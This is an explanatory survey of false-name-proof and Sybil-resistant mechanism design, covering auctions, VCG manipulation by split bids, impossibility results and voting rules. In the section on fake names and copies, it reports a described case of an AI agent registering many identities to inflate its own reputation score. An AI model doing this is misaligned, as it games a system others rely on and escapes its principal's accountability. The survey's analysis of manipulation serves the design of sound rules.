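# False-name-proof and Sybil-resistant mechanism design

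## The problem: one participant with many identities

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and computer science that designs rules for auctions, elections and the sharing of money. The rules are meant to produce good results even when every participant acts in their own interest. Most of the field's classic results assume that each participant appears only once. False-name-proof mechanism design drops that assumption and studies which rules still work when one participant can open any number of accounts, and what people give up by using those rules.

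Suppose an organiser divides 12 units of a good equally among all registered names. If three people register once each, each receives 4 units. If one of them, Ana, also registers under a second name, each of the four names receives 3 units, and Ana collects 6. The other two each drop from 4 units to 3, so her gain comes entirely from them. With three names she would collect 7.2 units, and with ten she would collect 10.

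Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, give a formula for the general case. If the prize is R, a player who registers x identities while everyone else registers y in total receives Rx/(x + y). If identities are free, the player gains from every extra one. A small registration fee does not remove the incentive to register several. In their example, the prize is 10, the others hold three identities and each identity costs 0.1. The player is left with 2.4 if she registers one identity and 3.8 if she registers two. If we extend the calculation, her best choice is fourteen, which leaves her with about 6.8.

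### What strategy-proofness covers

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome, such as a winner, a price or a set of shares. The reports may be bids, ratings or votes. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) illustrates the trouble with insincere reports through a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays her own bid. A bidder who values the item at $100 bids only $70, hoping to pay less. A more cautious rival who values it at $90 bids $80 and wins, so the item goes to the bidder who values it less.

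A mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent ever gains by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report. The standard example is the second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so bidding below her value cannot lower her price and may lose her the item.

Strategy-proofness does not rule out Ana's trick. Equal sharing is trivially strategy-proof because nobody reports a preference, so Ana told no lie about what she wants. Strategy-proofness compares different reports from the same agent while holding the list of participants fixed, but Ana changed that list.

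The same problem arises under rules where participants report their preferences. Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof, since voting for the option you like less can never help you. In an example from Conitzer and Yokoo, one agent prefers A and two prefer B. The agent who prefers A creates two more accounts and votes three times, so A wins three to two.

### Agents, identities and the properties of a rule

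An agent is the person, firm or mind that has interests. An identity is a name or account under which reports arrive, and one agent may control several. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) formalizes this distinction. Each bidder i has a set of one or more identifiers, φ(i), and only bidder i knows what it contains. Different bidders' sets do not overlap, so nobody can bid under another real bidder's name. Goods and payments go to identifiers, but a bidder's utility is the value to her of everything her identifiers won, taken together, minus everything they paid. Because her utility combines the results of all her identifiers, she can gain from using a second one.

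In their definition, an auction is false-name-proof when every bidder's dominant strategy is to report her true preferences under one identifier and submit nothing under the rest. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other bidders do. The alternatives include lying under a single identifier, so a false-name-proof mechanism is also strategy-proof. They also include submitting nothing under any identifier, which gives zero utility, so no agent is better off staying away than taking part.

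Usage varies between fields. Computing papers tend to use the term Sybil-proof, and some of them mean only that extra identities bring no gain, without requiring truthful reports. Sybil-resistant is a looser term for anything that limits the number or effect of extra identities without ruling out every gain from them. In voting theory, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, call a rule false-name-proof if a voter never gains by casting the same ballot again, and strongly false-name-proof if additional ballots never help even when they differ from the voter's real one. Most authors use false-name-proof in the strong sense, which is also its meaning from here on unless the weaker one is mentioned. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, uses anonymity-proof for voting rules that are false-name-proof and also satisfy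 participation.

A rule is anonymous if its result does not depend on which identity made which report. This does not mean that the participants are hiding, although the literature also calls the internet an "anonymous environment" in that everyday sense. Equal sharing is anonymous because swapping two names on the list changes nothing. A rule that gave 4 units each to three people named in advance would not be anonymous. It would defeat Ana, but only because somebody had already established who was who.

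Treating some accounts as special does not solve the problem for voting rules that pick a single winner without using chance. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that any such rule that satisfies participation and even the weak form of false-name-proofness must be anonymous. To see why, suppose a second voter arrives whose preferences are identical to yours. False-name-proofness means you cannot prefer the new result to the old one, since the newcomer might have been your own second account. Participation means the newcomer, who shares your preferences, cannot prefer the old result to the new one. Since the model allows no ties in anyone's preferences, the two results must be the same. So a duplicate ballot changes nothing, and neither does replacing you with your duplicate, because we can add the duplicate first and then remove you. Repeating the swap for each voter shows that the result does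 not depend on who cast which ballot.

It follows that a voting rule with both properties can respond to which opinions are present in the electorate, but not to how many people hold them.

### Where the question came from

Computer scientists discovered the problem twice within about three years, first in auctions and then, separately, in network security. In *A Limitation of the Generalized Vickrey Auction in Electronic Commerce*, Sakurai, Yokoo and Matsubara (1999) studied auctions on the early commercial internet, where a second e-mail address cost almost nothing. They examined the generalized Vickrey auction, which extends the second-price auction to several goods sold at once and had the strongest theoretical support of any design. They found that it could lose its guarantee of truthful bidding when bidders used false names, and they also proved an impossibility result. Economists had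 already written extensively about collusion, but Sakurai and colleagues pointed out that using a false name is easier than arranging a conspiracy, and wrote that nobody had yet discussed how well auctions resist false names.

*The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 workshop paper by Douceur of Microsoft Research, addresses the problem in peer-to-peer systems, which spread data over many strangers' computers with no central server. These systems store copies on several machines in case one loses the data, or split a task among several so that no single machine learns too much. Both precautions fail if the several machines are one machine under several names. Douceur separates the entity, the actual computer, from the identity it presents over the network, which is the same distinction as between agent and identity. He argues that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always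 possible except under unrealistic conditions. Brian Zill suggested the name, after F. R. Schreiber's 1973 book *Sybil*, about a woman whose psychiatrist diagnosed multiple personalities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* gives pseudospoofing as an earlier term.

The two fields met because both had guarantees that applied to accounts, while one participant could control several accounts. Auction theorists could guarantee that no bidder gains by lying, and systems engineers could guarantee that a network survives as long as the share of misbehaving members does not exceed a limit. Douceur quantifies the damage to the second guarantee: if a system tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities, and each faulty machine can present g identities, the system tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty machines. For example, a network that tolerates one faulty identity in three tolerates only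 one faulty machine in fifteen when each faulty machine presents five identities.

The two literatures make different assumptions about who cheats. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna describe the difference in terms of the cost of a new identity. Ordinary mechanism design in effect treats this cost as infinite for everyone. Work on Sybil attacks treats it as zero or finite for a single attacker and infinite for the honest participants. Work on false names mostly treats it as zero for everyone, so any participant could act like Ana, and the analyst has to work out what happens when they all respond to that incentive. Conitzer and Yokoo noted the connection between the literatures in 2010, but Mazorra Roig and Della Penna still described them as largely separate in 2023.

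The problem has since spread well beyond auctions. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) lists studies of false names in voting, matching, file-sharing, data sharing for machine learning, and blockchain airdrops, which are free handouts of digital tokens. An airdrop that pays per account is a real instance of Ana's case. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) extends the question to markets for indivisible goods, because in decentralised systems an identity is just a cryptographic key, which anyone can generate for free.

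### Fake names, collusion and copies

The earlier list of four entries with 3 units each could describe quite different situations, and a rule whose only input is the list must treat them all alike.

Ana may hold two accounts, so that one agent has 6 units. Or she may have persuaded a neighbour, Dan, who had no interest in the share-out, to register and pass his 3 units to her for a small fee. *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (Yokoo, 2010) treats false names as a very restricted form of collusion like Dan's, in which the partners had no wish to take part, act on the bidder's behalf and receive a side payment.

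Collusion is much broader than false-name manipulation, since the partners may have stakes of their own. The usual safeguard against it is group-strategy-proofness, which means that no group can misreport in a way that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. Yokoo and colleagues use simple examples to show that neither group-strategy-proofness nor false-name-proofness implies the other.

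Suppose a seller fixes a price and draws the winner at random from everyone who claims to value the item above that price. No group of bidders can do better by lying if they can't compensate each other. For example, a friend who doesn't want the item could enter to improve your odds, but he would be worse off if he won, because he would have to pay for it. You can, however, improve your odds by entering under ten names yourself, because you get the item if any of them is drawn.

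The reverse case has two goods and two bidders. One bidder values the goods at 10 and 9, the other at 9 and 10, and each values the pair at 18. For the preferences the example allows, the generalized Vickrey auction is false-name-proof. With truthful bids, each bidder wins her favourite, pays 8 and gains 2. If both pretend to value only their favourites, each pays nothing and gains 10. This requires both bidders to cooperate, and neither could achieve it alone by inventing other bidders.

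Checking documents does not clear up the difference either. Conitzer and Yokoo consider a manipulator who uses somebody else's papers to answer an identity check. This is collusion if the other person agreed and identity theft if not. Their methods against false names are not meant for either case.

Ana might also be a digital mind, and the fourth entry a running copy of her. The question is then whether the copy counts as a new participant. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses whether seventeen instances of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. That test is hard to apply. A copy may carry over only the model's weights (the trained numbers that fix its behaviour), or also the standing instructions, or even the whole conversation so far, and once two copies exist it is unclear which is the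 original.

Whether Ana gains depends on the answer. If the copy has interests of its own, there are four claimants with 3 units each, and Ana has 1 unit less than before she copied herself. If she cares about the copy's share as much as her own, she may regard the pair as 2 units ahead. If the copy passes everything back to her, her case is hard to distinguish from Dan's. Ana's two human companions each lose a unit in all three versions, so they have a complaint. Whether the copy also has a claim to its 3 units is a moral question.

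The theorems on false names concern fake names with no new agent behind them. In the model of Yokoo and colleagues, the set of bidders is fixed before anyone acts, and whatever a bidder's extra identifiers win counts as hers. Voting models let the number of voters vary, but an extra ballot still matters only through its effect on the voter who cast it. No agent in either model can create another agent. An impossibility theorem about false names therefore doesn't prove that copying must ruin every good rule, and a false-name-proof rule may still treat copies unjustly.

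Practical guidance on AI systems often assumes an answer to the question of who counts as one participant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an AI agent that registers many identities and uses them to raise its own reputation score. The proposed control binds each agent to a verified principal, the human who answers for it, so that a reputation system can discard endorsements that all trace back to one principal. This seems basically right to me for software that works on someone's behalf, since the principal's interest is the one at stake. It doesn't help when the copies' own interests are in dispute.

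### Two ways to respond

One response is to accept that people will hold several accounts and design the rule so that using more than one never benefits them. This requires no documents or knowledge of who anyone is, a large advantage on the open internet. But such rules can be very unresponsive to what participants want. Conitzer and Yokoo observe that deciding an election by coin flip is perfectly false-name-proof, because votes don't affect the result. Much of the theory is about how far a false-name-proof rule can improve on that.

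The other response controls how identities are issued. Douceur proposed a trusted agency that certifies them. The survey of solutions to the Sybil attack classified 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certification or stated the problem without offering a remedy. Conitzer and Yokoo examine simpler methods and find weaknesses in each. Puzzles that tell humans from computers stop a program from opening thousands of accounts but don't stop a person from opening three by hand. A limit on registrations from one internet address has to be generous because many people may share the address. Asking for a social security number would work better but would drive most users away.

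Partial control may be enough against a spammer, who needs many accounts, but Ana needed only one extra name to raise her share by half. Even the stronger checks work less well for AI agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that existing proofs of personhood rely on a person's body or social ties, whereas an AI agent's capabilities can be copied at almost no cost. It suggests that proof of uniqueness might rely instead on fingerprints of the underlying model, statements from the operator or a deposit the operator could lose.

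The two responses can work together. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* considers an organiser who cannot prevent people from holding multiple accounts but can influence how many they obtain. The organiser wants a high chance of choosing the correct winner and a statistical measure of how far to trust the result. With the prize of 10 and three other identities on the list, a fee of 0.1 per identity makes it best to hold fourteen, and holding one is best only once the fee passes 1.5. That is a high fee compared with an honest participant's share of 2.5. A rule that paid less for the second account could deter it with a lower fee.

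## Auctions in which one bidder poses as several

Sakurai and colleagues first found the false-name problem in the generalized Vickrey auction, usually called the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction after the three economists whose work it combines. It is a combinatorial auction, in which the seller offers several items at once and bidders can name a price for any combination of them. Such auctions are useful when items are complements, meaning they are worth more together than separately. For example, an airline may have no use for a take-off slot in one city unless it also gets a landing slot in another.

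The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the allocation with the highest total value according to the bids. Each winner pays the loss its presence causes the other bidders, which is the total value they would have received if the winner had stayed away minus the total value they receive with the winner present. With one item, this is the second-price auction, since without the winner the item would have gone to the second-highest bidder. If every bidder has one identity, VCG is strategy-proof and Pareto efficient.

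### A losing bidder who wins for nothing

Suppose the seller offers items A and B. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10, bidder 2 values it at 8, and neither values a single item. If both bid truthfully, bidder 1 wins the pair. Without her, bidder 2 would have won the pair, which he values at 8, so she pays 8 and gains 2.

Now bidder 2 opens two accounts. One bids 10 for A alone and the other bids 10 for B alone. Their bids total 20, which beats bidder 1's 10, so they win both items. The A account owes the difference between the highest total value the others could receive without it and the value they receive with it. Without it, the others could receive at most 10, either by giving bidder 1 the pair or by giving B to the B account. With it, they still receive 10, because the B account gets its item. The A account therefore owes nothing, and by the same calculation neither does the B account.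 Bidder 2 pays nothing for a pair he values at 8, and the seller's revenue falls from 8 to 0.

The two accounts together caused all of bidder 1's loss, but neither caused it alone, because if either had stayed away, the other's bid would still have been as high as bidder 1's. VCG charges each winner separately, so neither account pays for the loss they caused together.

Bidder 2's accounts can each bid less than 10. If each bids x, between 5 and 10, both win and each pays 10 − x, so he profits if x exceeds 6. Bidding far more than 10 also works, and then he doesn't have to guess bidder 1's bid. The risk is that another bidder does the same. If two bidders each enter a pair of accounts that bid 1,000 per item, the winner pays 2,000 for two items worth about 10 together.

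A bidder who would win under her own name can also use false names to pay less. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, a bidder values each of two items at 7 and the pair at 14, while her rival wants only the pair and values it at 12. If she bids under one name, she wins both items and pays 12. If she instead uses two names, each bidding 7 for a different item, she still wins both but pays 5 for each, or 10 in total.

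### Why no efficient auction avoids this

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof combinatorial auction is Pareto efficient, so no change to VCG's payments can make it false-name-proof while keeping its efficient allocation. Their proof supposes that an auction with both properties exists and compares three situations. It uses letters for the values, but the numbers from the last example also work. Each situation has two items and a rival who wants only the pair and values it at 12.

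In the first situation, one bidder wants only A and another wants only B, and each values their item at 7. Efficiency requires that these two win, since 14 is more than 12. If the bidder who wants A had valued it at only 5.1, she would still have won, because 5.1 plus 7 is more than 12. She would have paid at most 5.1, since otherwise she would have done better not to bid. If the auction charged her more than 5.1 when she values A at 7, she would claim to value it at 5.1. So she pays at most 5.1, and the same goes for the bidder who wants B.

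In the second situation, a single bidder values each item at 7 and the pair at 14, and the efficient allocation gives her both. She can reproduce the first situation exactly by bidding under two names, and she then pays at most 10.2. A false-name-proof auction must therefore charge her at most 10.2 when she uses one name.

In the third situation, a single bidder values each item at 5.5 and the pair at 11. An efficient auction gives both items to the rival. But if this bidder claims values of 7 and 14, the bids match those in the second situation, and she gets both items for at most 10.2. She gains at least 0.8 by lying, so the auction is not strategy-proof, which contradicts the assumption.

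An efficient auction has to charge about 12 for a pair of items to keep out a bidder who values the pair at 11, but it can charge two separate small bidders at most about 5 each. The bidder could therefore pose as two small bidders and get the pair for about 10, so the auction can't be both efficient and false-name-proof. The proof doesn't assume that the auction treats all identities alike, so favouring some accounts over others doesn't help an auctioneer who doesn't know who owns them.

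### When VCG is safe

Yokoo and colleagues also found that VCG is false-name-proof if U is concave over bidders, where U(Y) is the highest total value that a group of bidders Y could get from all the items on sale. U is concave over bidders if adding newcomers to a group never raises U by more than adding the same newcomers to a smaller group within it.

The condition comes straight out of the payment formula. Take two identities, 1 and 2, that belong to the same agent, and let Y be everyone else. Compare her total payment under two names with what she would pay if she placed both bids under one. The difference is

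U(Y with 1) + U(Y with 2) − U(Y) − U(Y with both).

When U is concave, this sum is never negative, so bidding under a second name never saves money. In the example with bidders 1 and 2, Y contains only bidder 1, and the sum is 10 + 10 − 10 − 20 = −10. Bidder 2 would have paid 10 if he had placed both bids under one name, but he paid nothing by splitting them.

Concavity holds when bidders regard the items as substitutes, meaning that a bidder who wants an item at the current prices still wants it after the prices of other items rise. Bidders for identical units meet this condition if each additional unit is worth no more to them than the one before. The condition fails when, for example, a bidder needs a landing slot to use a take-off slot.

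The condition must hold for all the bids the auction allows, as well as for bidders' true values. In the opening example, both bidders want the pair or nothing. For such bidders, U is the highest value anyone places on the pair, which is concave. Bidder 2 could cheat only because the auction accepted bids for single items, which neither real bidder wanted. A seller who knows that nobody wants the items separately can make VCG safe by refusing single-item bids, but sellers rarely know that.

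### Repairs

The Set mechanism puts all the items into one bundle and sells it by a second-price auction. It is false-name-proof, but wasteful whenever different bidders want different items. Much of the later work is on finding less wasteful false-name-proof rules.

Guo and Conitzer (2012), in *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal*, describe two tests from earlier work for whether an auction is false-name-proof. Yokoo's test uses prices. Under mild conditions, every strategy-proof auction is equivalent to one that offers each bidder a price for every bundle, based only on the other bids, and gives her the bundle she likes best at those prices. The auction is false-name-proof exactly when a group of identities never pays less in total for its items than one identity would pay for all of them if the rest of the group were absent.

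The other test, from Todo, Iwasaki, Yokoo and Sakurai in 2009, needs only the allocation rule. They proved that some payment rule will make an allocation rule false-name-proof if and only if the allocation rule satisfies weak monotonicity and subadditivity. Weak monotonicity, the known condition for strategy-proofness, requires that if a bidder's new report changes what she receives, the new report must favour the new bundle over the old one at least as much as her old report did. Subadditivity applies when several identities win the pieces of a bundle. It requires that a single identity must not lose if it values the whole bundle at more than the sum of the lowest values at which each of them would still have won its piece.

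The efficient allocation fails this test. If a rival offers 12 for the pair and two identities bid 7 each for one item, the identities win. Either could lower its bid to just over 5 and still win if the other kept bidding 7, so their lowest winning bids sum to just over 10. But a single bidder who values the pair at 11 loses to the same rival. A designer can use the test to reject a rule before working out any payments.

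The best-known improvement on the Set mechanism is the Leveled Division Set protocol. Its designer fixes a reserve price for each item and a series of levels. At the top level the items form one bundle, and at lower levels the auctioneer can divide them in a few permitted ways. The bids determine the level, and VCG runs within it.

Guo and Conitzer describe a version with three items, A, B and C, and a reserve price of 1 for each:

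- If at least two bidders value the three items together at 3 or more, the auctioneer sells them as one bundle by a second-price auction.
- If nobody does, the auctioneer may split off either A or C from the other two. An imaginary bidder who values every item at 1 joins in, and VCG runs over the permitted divisions.
- If exactly one bidder does, she is the only winner. She can buy everything for 3, or take what she would have won under the divided sale.

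This is why splitting doesn't help a bidder who wants all three items. If no rival offers 3 or more for the whole set, she can buy it for 3 under her own name, and buying it in two pieces costs at least as much because of the imaginary bidder. If a rival does offer 3 or more and she splits her bid, that rival becomes the only winner.

The protocol can be manipulated, however, if bidders can abandon an account without paying for what it wins, as they can when accounts are free to open. Suppose, in the three-item version, that one person bids 2.2 for A and B together and another values A alone at 1.1. If the second bidder uses only her own name, she loses, because selling A and B together and leaving C with the imaginary bidder is worth 3.2, while selling her A and leaving B and C with the imaginary bidder is worth 3.1. If she adds a second account that bids 2.9 for B and C together, the best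 division gives A to her first account at a price of 1 and B and C to her second account, which she abandons without paying.

A bidder in a VCG auction can also gain by abandoning a false account after it wins, even when false names would otherwise be useless. Guo and Conitzer give an example in which one bidder offers 4 for A and B together, another offers 2 for B, and a third values A at 1. No set of false names helps the third bidder if she has to pay for everything she wins. But if she enters a second account that bids 4 for B, her first account wins A for free, and she can abandon the second, which wins B.

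An auction that withstands this must be false-name-proof, and a truthful bidder must never benefit when another bidder joins, which is population monotonicity applied to auctions. The Set mechanism meets both requirements. VCG meets them if, for every group of bidders, an additional item is worth less to the group the more items it already has. Guo and Conitzer show that this condition is also necessary if the possible bidders include some who value each item independently of the others.

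Sellers might prefer to deal with withdrawn bids directly. They could ask for deposits, but small ones may not deter anyone and large ones keep honest bidders away. They could rerun the auction after a withdrawal, but then an honest winner may end up with less, and the cheat may have learned what the others bid. The worry is realistic, since bidders have withdrawn winning bids in the United States government's radio spectrum auctions.

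### What the repairs cost

Guo and Conitzer compare the auctions by their worst-case efficiency, the lowest share of the best achievable total value that an auction can deliver. With m items, the Set mechanism always delivers at least 1/m, because the winner values the whole bundle at least as much as any other bidder values the items they would get in the best allocation. It may deliver no more than that when m bidders each want a different item. Iwasaki and colleagues had earlier shown that no false-name-proof auction can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1), under the minor condition that a bidder who is winning everything keeps winning if the seller adds an item that only she wants. With nine items, that limit is a fifth of the achievable value, compared with the Set mechanism's guarantee of a ninth. Guo and Conitzer prove that if the auction must also withstand withdrawal, the limit falls to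 1/m, so no such auction can beat the Set mechanism by this measure. An auction may do much better than its worst case on ordinary bids.

False names cost the auctioneer far more when it is buying than when it is selling. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues, 2011) considers a buyer who needs a set of sellers who can do a job together, such as the owners of the links on a route through a network. A strategy-proof auction pays each winner the highest price at which that winner would still have been chosen. Suppose one firm can carry the traffic at a cost of 2 and the only alternative costs 8. Under VCG the firm receives 8. If it claims to be two firms that each own half of the route at a cost of 1, each half could have charged 7 and still won, so the firm receives 14, and it would receive even more with more names.

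Iwasaki and colleagues propose a penalty on large teams. The buyer doubles a team's total cost for each member after the first, then picks the team with the lowest result. If a seller pretends to be two, the highest total price at which she can win falls to half or less, so being paid twice brings no gain. If she pretends to be three, that price falls to a quarter or less, so her three payments add up to at most three quarters of what she would have received honestly.

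With n sellers, the buyer may then pay up to about 2ⁿ times a reasonable competitive price. Iwasaki and colleagues define that price as the total the buyer would pay in the cheapest equilibrium of an auction where winners receive what they bid. They also prove that the overpayment under every false-name-proof rule grows this fast in the worst case.

Suppose a lone seller can win with any price up to 1 when a rival charges 1. If she pretends to be two sellers in a chain, the prices the two can get must add up to no more than 1, or she would gain by pretending. So at least one can get no more than 1/2. If that one pretends to be two in turn, at least one of the new names can get no more than 1/4. After ten such steps, at least one of the eleven names in the chain can get no more than 1/1,024.

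Now suppose the eleven are real, separate sellers. Ten have no costs, and the one in that position has a cost slightly above 1/1,024. The rule must reject the chain even if the rival charges 1, because one person using eleven names could submit the same bids. The buyer therefore pays the rival, whose real cost may be zero, at least 1, when competition from the chain should have held the price to about a thousandth of that.

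The doubling rule also assumes that each seller owns only one link. For sellers who own several, the same researchers designed a version with a reserve cost, r, which is the most the buyer will spend. This version adds a penalty of r/2 to a team of two and 3r/4 to a team of three, with the penalty approaching r as teams grow. With r = 10, the firm in the example still receives 8 under one name, but only 2 for each of two names. The buyer never pays more than r in total, but sometimes no team qualifies and the job goes undone.

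In simulations with honest sellers on 100 random networks, each with 40 points and 200 links, this version achieved on average about 80% of the surplus of VCG with the same reserve cost, and never less than about 60%. The loss of surplus was therefore moderate in these small simulations, although it is very large in the worst case. When the paper was written, it was an open question whether any false-name-proof rule always buys a team when sellers own several links.

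### The case for leaving VCG alone

Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014), in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, argue that an auctioneer who cares about efficiency should use VCG and tolerate false names when the degree to which items complement each other is bounded. They say this condition holds in many important practical auctions. They show that in such cases VCG achieves at least a constant share of the best total value even when bidders use false names, whereas the share that false-name-proof auctions can guarantee must shrink as the number of items grows. They argue that the damage to efficiency is small, even though an individual bidder may profit greatly from false names.

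I think this is right about efficiency, but it depends on the bound on complementarity. In the example with bidders 1 and 2, each item is worth nothing without the other, so the items complement each other without limit. If bidder 2 valued the pair at 0.1 instead of 8, he could still win it for free with his two bids of 10, and the auction would deliver 1% of the achievable value. This is an equilibrium, because bidder 1 would have to pay 20 to take both items from him, which is more than they are worth to her. As bidder 2's value approaches zero, so does the share of the achievable value that the auction delivers.

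The other reservation is that efficiency measures only who gets the items. An auction with a good efficiency guarantee can still leave the seller with nothing, or let an honest bidder lose to two invented rivals. The guarantee also applies to outcomes in equilibrium, where each bidder responds well to the others. False-name-proof auctions are simpler for bidders, because bidding truthfully under a single name is best whatever anyone else does.

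### One item, and the end of lotteries

With a single item, the second-price auction is both efficient and false-name-proof. Unlike some auctions on social networks, it doesn't pay bidders for bringing in others, so an invented bidder can only raise the price or win in its owner's place. In *Characterization of Revenue Monotonicity in Combinatorial Auctions*, Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo show that if extra bidders never cause the item to go unsold, a deterministic single-item auction is false-name-proof exactly when it is strategy-proof and its revenue never falls as bidders join. With several items, false-name-proofness conflicts with this revenue property under mild assumptions. Todo and colleagues give a case in which the Leveled Division Set protocol earns 6 with five bidders and 8 after one of them leaves.

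Sellers sometimes don't want the item to go to the highest bidder. Concert organisers often sell tickets below the market price so that devoted fans with little money have a chance. Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind digital currencies, choose at random who adds the next batch of transactions so that power doesn't concentrate. Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (*On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, 2024) asked which rules can achieve such aims when participants can create extra identities for free.

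The second-price auction, with ties broken by an even draw, is the only rule that meets five conditions. First, a bidder who places no value on the item pays nothing. Second, the item always goes to someone. Third, the rule treats identities symmetrically. Fourth, truthful bidding is always best for someone with one identity. Fifth, nobody who bids truthfully gains by adding one more identity, whatever that identity bids. The fifth condition is weaker than full false-name-proofness, which makes the result stronger. Without the fifth condition, many other rules would qualify, including a free lottery among all participants.

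The proof begins with a bidder who values the item at 10, facing rivals who all value it at 6. Suppose the rule sometimes gives the item to one of the rivals. She can add an account that bids 6 and has the same chance of winning as each of them. When it wins, it pays at most 6, so she gains at least 4. To deter her, the rule must reduce her expected gain each time another rival appears, by at least 4/n times her chance of losing when there are n apparent rivals. If that chance stayed above some fixed level, the reductions would add up without limit, because the series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on has no upper limit. But her expected gain can't exceed 10, so her chance of losing must come arbitrarily close to zero for some numbers of rivals.

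It follows that she gains about 4 against a large crowd of rivals, and at least 4 against just one, since adding rivals never raises her gain. In general, she must gain at least the difference between her value and that of a single lower rival. Suppose the rival's value is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Under a symmetric rule that always allocates the item, her gain averages 5, and so does the difference between the two values. Her gain therefore can't exceed the difference, which leaves nothing for the lower bidder. Pan and colleagues extend the argument from two bidders to any number by induction.

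A designer can't achieve more outcomes with symmetric mechanisms by tolerating extra accounts. Pan and colleagues show this with a version of the revelation principle, which lets theorists study truthful rules in place of all rules. If a symmetric mechanism reliably produces some outcome while bidders use extra accounts as part of their best strategies, a rule that asks bidders for their values directly can produce the same outcome with truthful bidders who use one account each.

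If the seller may keep the item, more auctions are false-name-proof, including a second-price auction with a fixed reserve price. Another is a rule under which each additional identity halves the chance that anyone gets the item, so extra accounts are unprofitable because they lower everyone's chances. A limited form of lottery is also possible when there are several identical items and each bidder wants only one. With 100 tickets, for example, the seller can sometimes take the 101 highest bidders and leave one out at random. This exception does not cover a ticket tout who wants many tickets.

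A weaker requirement is that extra accounts don't increase a bidder's profit on average. Pan and colleagues call a rule Bayesian Sybil-proof if it meets this requirement given what the bidder believes about the others' values, and assuming the others bid truthfully under one identity each. Under their lottery rule, the seller sets a ticket price that rises with the number of bids. If at least two bids reach it, the seller draws the winner from those bidders at random, and the winner pays the ticket price. Otherwise the seller runs a second-price auction. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are ten bids, the ticket price is 0.9, and a lottery takes place about 26% of the time. Bidders do at least as well on average as in a second-price auction.

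An extra account improves a bidder's odds in the draw but raises the ticket price. If no rival reaches that price, the extra account creates a lottery between her own accounts, and she pays the ticket price instead of the second-highest bid. On average, these higher payments outweigh the better odds. But an extra account can be profitable if she knows enough about her rivals' bids. Suppose she values the item at 1 and learns that exactly two of her nine rivals have bid 0.95. With one account, she has a one-in-three chance to gain 0.1. With two, the ticket price rises to about 0.91, but she has an even chance to gain about 0.09, so her expected gain is higher. The seller also has to know how values are distributed to set the price, and that distribution is hard to learn in anonymous online markets.

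### Bidders with limited budgets

These results assume that bidders can pay whatever an item is worth to them. When budgets limit them, the standard design is the adaptive clinching auction, which Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan introduced in 2008 for many units of one good. As the price gradually rises, each bidder clinches, at the current price, any remaining units that the others can no longer afford. For example, if ten units are on sale and the other bidders have 6 to spend in total, the remaining bidder starts to clinch units when the price passes 0.6, because the others can then no longer afford all ten. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy as long as nobody can claim a larger budget than they have, and the result is Pareto optimal.

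*Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) settled an open question by proving that the generalized adaptive clinching auction withstands false names when it sells a fixed supply of a divisible good. A bidder who splits into any finite number of identities, reporting any values under them, never does better than with one truthful identity, provided that their declared budgets add up to no more than her true budget. Each identity clinches only what the others can't afford, and when she splits, her second identity's budget counts toward what the others can afford. The result doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem of Yokoo and colleagues, which depends on goods that complement each other, because the units here are interchangeable.

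The limit on budgets is easier to enforce than a limit on names. The auctioneer can require bidders to deposit the money they declare, and a bidder with ten accounts has no more money to deposit than she had with one. Zhang and colleagues use this to design a trading pool for digital currencies, where new accounts are free. Their guarantee requires both the budget limit and a weaker notion of efficiency. They prove, without involving false names, that if traders could overstate their budgets, no deterministic rule could combine even this weaker efficiency with truthful bidding.

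## Votes in which one voter casts many ballots

Someone who bids under a false name in an auction may win an item she doesn't want and have to pay for it. Voting under a false name doesn't carry this risk, so Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, consider false names more likely when a decision involves no payments.

Extra ballots also let a voter vote tactically without abandoning her favourite candidate. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a voter whose favourite is A but who votes for B, because A has no realistic chance and she wants to keep C out. With a second ballot, she can vote for A as well.

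### Conitzer's theorem

Conitzer considers rules that take any collection of complete rankings and return a probability of winning for each alternative. The rules are anonymous, and he adds participation, false-name-proofness in the strong sense, and neutrality, which means that the rule treats all alternatives symmetrically. The rules that meet all these conditions are exactly those of the following form:

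- With some fixed probability k, the rule picks an alternative uniformly at random and ignores the ballots.
- Otherwise, it draws two alternatives at random. If there is at least one ballot and every ballot ranks the same one of the two higher, that one wins. If not, a fair coin decides between them.

The designer can choose only k, and the rule responds most to the voters when k is zero. Suppose k is zero, there are three alternatives, and 99 voters rank them a, b, c while one ranks them b, a, c. The rule draws each pair with probability one third. If it draws a and c, a wins, and if it draws b and c, b wins. If it draws a and b, the ballots disagree and the coin decides. So a and b each win with probability one half, and c never wins. These probabilities would be the same if 50 or 99 of the voters ranked them b, a, c. If the one dissenter had not voted, a would have won with probability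 two thirds and b with probability one third.

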